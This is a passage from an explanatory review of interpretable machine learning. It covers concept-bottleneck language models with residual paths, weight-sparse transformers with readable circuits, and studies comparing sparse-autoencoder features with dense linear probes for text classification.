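Both learners produce the same kind of tree, so the differences of 2.7 and 4.2 points do not show how much accuracy is lost to transparency. The larger loss comes from the tree itself, since ordinary image networks classify well over 90% of these colour photos correctly. Both learners work directly on pixels, and averaging many photos of dogs in different positions produces a blur. The approach works better on clothing because the pictures line up, and the tree's average images of shirts, trousers and shoes are easy to recognise.

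### Language models built to be readable

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well it does this, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models with a bottleneck of 623 named concepts, extracted automatically from a collection of simple stories. To prevent leakage, they trained the second stage on the concept labels instead of the first stage's scores.

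When the model could use only these concepts, its perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary language model. The researchers then added a second path, called a residual, that goes around the bottleneck. In its simplest form the model computes

prediction = F(concepts) + r(input),

where F is readable and r is not. In their preferred design, F learns as if r did not exist, and r learns only to correct F's predictions. Someone who switches off the residual therefore gets back exactly the model that would have resulted from training F alone. This design had the lowest perplexity of the four readable models in the study. Changing a concept by hand also affected its output about twice as strongly as in a model with an unrestricted residual.

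The paper's abstract reports that such models match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", and it calls the trade-off an artefact of model design. The detailed results support a weaker claim. Residuals close most of the gap in perplexity, and the preferred model is larger, with 6.0 million parameters compared with 4.2 million in the ordinary one. Nobody can read the residual that restores the performance. Two passages with identical concept scores can lead to different predictions, so knowing all 623 scores is not enough to work out what the model will predict. Unlike the black box in a partially interpretable tree, the residual contributes to every prediction.

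A much larger model of this type, Steerling-8B, has about 33,000 labelled concepts. Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depended mainly on about 500 of them at a time. That is still too many for a person to combine, and restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable without naming any concepts in advance. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit then has only a few connections, which a person can follow one by one.

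To measure transparency, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while everything outside that part was frozen at its average value. A model counts as more transparent when these parts have fewer connections. The sparse model's parts were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

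The part that closes quotations has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a third component carries this information to the end of the text. Another part tracks whether one list sits inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers therefore expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made this error. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low count of connections. But the researchers chose tasks whose parts looked simple for this study, and each task took about a day of work.

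With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the parts smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Greater transparency therefore need not reduce accuracy if the model is made larger, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for training and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

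A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines individual weights instead of whole tasks. It reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Most weights in the sparse models are zero and count as explained, but so does a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights.

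The concept models and the sparse models differ in almost everything that matters for a comparison.

| | Concept model with residual | Weight-sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.0 million parameters | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Training text | Simple stories | Python code |
| What a person can read | Named concepts and their effect on the next word | Connections between units |
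| Measure of transparency | How predictions depend on the concepts | Connections needed for 20 small tasks |
| What stays opaque | The residual and the network that computes the concepts | Most of what the model does outside the tasks |
| Cost | Somewhat higher perplexity | 100 to 1,000 times more computing |

Neither measure of transparency involves readers who had no part in building the models. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the text is far simpler than what language models usually handle. Parity on children's stories is weak evidence of parity on legal documents, where 623 concepts would cover a much smaller share of what determines the next word.

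### Finding a concept inside a trained network

Most people who want a readable text classifier will start with an existing language model rather than train a new one. They can look for the concept among the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. The standard tool is a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation and adds up the weighted activations. Such a probe is dense, meaning it uses all the activations, and opaque, because individual activations have no clear meaning.

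A sparse autoencoder offers a possible alternative. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations a from a large dictionary of features:

a ≈ d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each z is the strength of that feature in the present text. Training keeps nearly all the z's at zero. The few that remain often seem to stand for something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms, and a classifier can use those instead of the raw activations.

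*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such classifiers with dense ones on 113 yes/no problems, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. The sparse classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. The dense classifiers applied five ordinary methods to the raw activations.

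The researchers tested whether adding the sparse methods to the other five would improve performance. For each problem, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. With plenty of examples, they picked a sparse classifier for 14 of the 113 problems, and the average AUC fell slightly. They had expected nameable features to help more when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, but they found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

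The result depends on how strong the dense classifiers are. When both kinds of classifier used only the last word of a text, the sparse ones beat the dense ones on 2.2% of the problems. This share rose to 19.6% when the sparse classifiers could use the whole text and the dense ones still used only the last word. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a dense classifier that could also use the whole text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason published results disagree, since a study that favoured sparse features had compared them with dense classifiers that used only the last word. They add that the models, data and ways of choosing features also differ, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

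Kantamneni and colleagues compared dense probes with classifiers built on sparse features on eight problems in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. The dense probes did better here too, even though a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. In one problem, the classifier had to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", would lead a reader to expect it to work in both languages.

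Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern when they classified requests to a chatbot. Dense probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of request. A single sparse feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Dense probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some relevant information, so choosing its features better would probably not have closed the whole gap.

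Dense probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and sparse autoencoders on new combinations of known concepts. In its toy example, the training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Both methods can fail on the missing pair when the network has to fit more concepts than it has activations. A slower method, which searches for the best few features separately for each input, succeeded in that example. The autoencoder therefore failed there because of its shortcut for finding features, not because it describes each input by a few of them.

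Some readers commenting on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, think the test is unfair to sparse features. One objects that all the problems used the same layer of the network. If a concept is easy to find only in another layer, a dense probe can still combine many weak clues, while a classifier with a few features cannot. Someone replying accepts this in principle but expects the effect to be small. Another commenter doubts that even a perfect set of features would outperform dense probes on such a test, and argues that features are mainly useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. A probe can find only concepts for which someone already has labelled examples.

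Discovery requires features that reflect the network rather than accidents of the autoencoder's training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same data with different random starting points. In GPT-2, an early language model, about 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. They traced this to a few enormous activations, which each run reconstructed from a different set of features. When they handled the dominant pattern in the activations separately, between 73% and 99.5% of features matched in the affected models. On Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, about 92% matched even without this correction, so unstable features probably do not explain why the sparse classifiers did worse on that model.

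Named features did make some faults in the data easier to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the most useful features for telling human writing from a chatbot's responded mainly to full stops. In that collection, the chatbot's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. The researchers later found the same fault with a dense probe by running it on millions of words of other text and checking where it responded most strongly. Smith and colleagues also used sparse features to find accidental formatting differences between their two sources of requests. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the dense probes.
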